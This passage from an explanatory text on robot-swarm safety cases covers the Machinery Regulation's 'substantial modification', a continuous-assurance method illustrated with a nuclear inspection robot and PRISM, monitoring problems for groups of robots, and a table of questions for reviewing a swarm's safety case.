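Growth can also break a limit on how many robots each person supervises. One of the cloakroom rules has each trained person monitor between five and 20 robots, so a swarm that grows from 20 robots to 50 needs at least three people instead of one.

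Under the Machinery Regulation, a person may take on the manufacturer's duties by making a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the manufacturer did not plan for and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The definition includes digital changes, so an operator who installs new coordination software should check whether that counts as one.

Teams often fail to keep a safety case up to date because the work is slow. Yan and colleagues note that engineers usually run their verification tools separately and then cite the results in the case. The tools don't rerun automatically when the software changes, so the case may still cite a proof about an older version.

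### Continuous assurance for one nuclear robot

Continuous assurance means keeping the argument up to date while the system operates and changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this and illustrates it with a single robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in a fixed order and measures radiation, slowing down above one threshold and stopping above a higher one to wait for someone to retrieve it.

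The proposal has three phases:

1. During design, engineers check the robot's control model and link the results to goals in the safety case.
2. During operation, monitors check the assumptions behind the goals. If an assumption fails, or confidence in a goal falls below a set level, such as 0.95, the goal reopens.
3. After a change, the team classifies each affected goal as valid, invalid or uncertain. It then decides which evidence to renew first, based on the cost and the importance for safety.

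So far, the researchers have built only the design phase. They checked every sequence of events in the model of the safety controller with one tool and found that the controller never gets stuck. They used PRISM to calculate risks such as the chance of entering a forbidden area. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a plug-in runs PRISM again and rewrites the matching part of the safety case. Engineers still have to link the first tool's results by hand and add the labels that later monitoring would need.

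Automation keeps the evidence current, but it doesn't ensure that the evidence supports the claim. According to the paper, one of its PRISM properties guarantees that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower mode. The formula checks only that, at some point, the robot is in that mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that failed to slow down at the first warning but did so at the second would pass. A separate check of the controller covers the speed command after each reading, but the plug-in would still place the weaker PRISM result under the stronger claim.

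Yan and colleagues reduce this risk by having engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, which software translates into the formulas. If a template is correct, engineers can reuse it without translating each requirement by hand. The four case studies, which include a mail-delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, don't cover emergent behaviour either.

Extending continuous assurance to a group would add at least two problems, one of which is frequent false alarms. If each robot's monitor wrongly reports a failed assumption once in 1,000 hours, a group of 50 robots will produce a false report every 20 hours on average. The team needs a rule for deciding which reports justify reopening the safety case, or it will soon start to ignore them.

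The other problem is that some assumptions concern the whole group. No single cloakroom robot can detect whether more than 10% of the robots have stalled. A fleet's coordinator could count them, but a swarm would need outside cameras or messages between the robots. Those messages may fail when the robots do, so the safety case needs evidence that the monitoring system still works during the failures it is meant to detect.

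### Questions for a reviewer

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| What exactly does the main claim cover? | "The swarm is safe", without a place, a number of machines or a failure rate |
| Which evidence comes from machines operating together? | A folder of test reports on single machines |
| What do all the machines share, and what happens when it fails? | "A swarm has no single point of failure" |
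| Which assumption would do the most harm if it were false? | The team lists no assumptions, or says that they are all equally safe |
| How many independent trials support each claim? | A total of flight hours or miles, even for faults that affect every machine at once |
| Where did the simulator and the real machines disagree? | "They didn't", or nobody compared them |
| Can the whole group take its fallback action at once? | A procedure for one machine, with no figures for space, battery or staff |
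| What could one hacked member make the others do? | "All messages are encrypted" |
| Which rule or standard covers the behaviour of the group? | A list of certificates for the individual machines |
| What changes would reopen the case, and who would notice them? | A date for an annual review and nothing else |
| Who can stop the operation if the operator wants to continue? | Only people who report to the operator |
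| Which test result would have made the team delay its application? | Nobody can name one |
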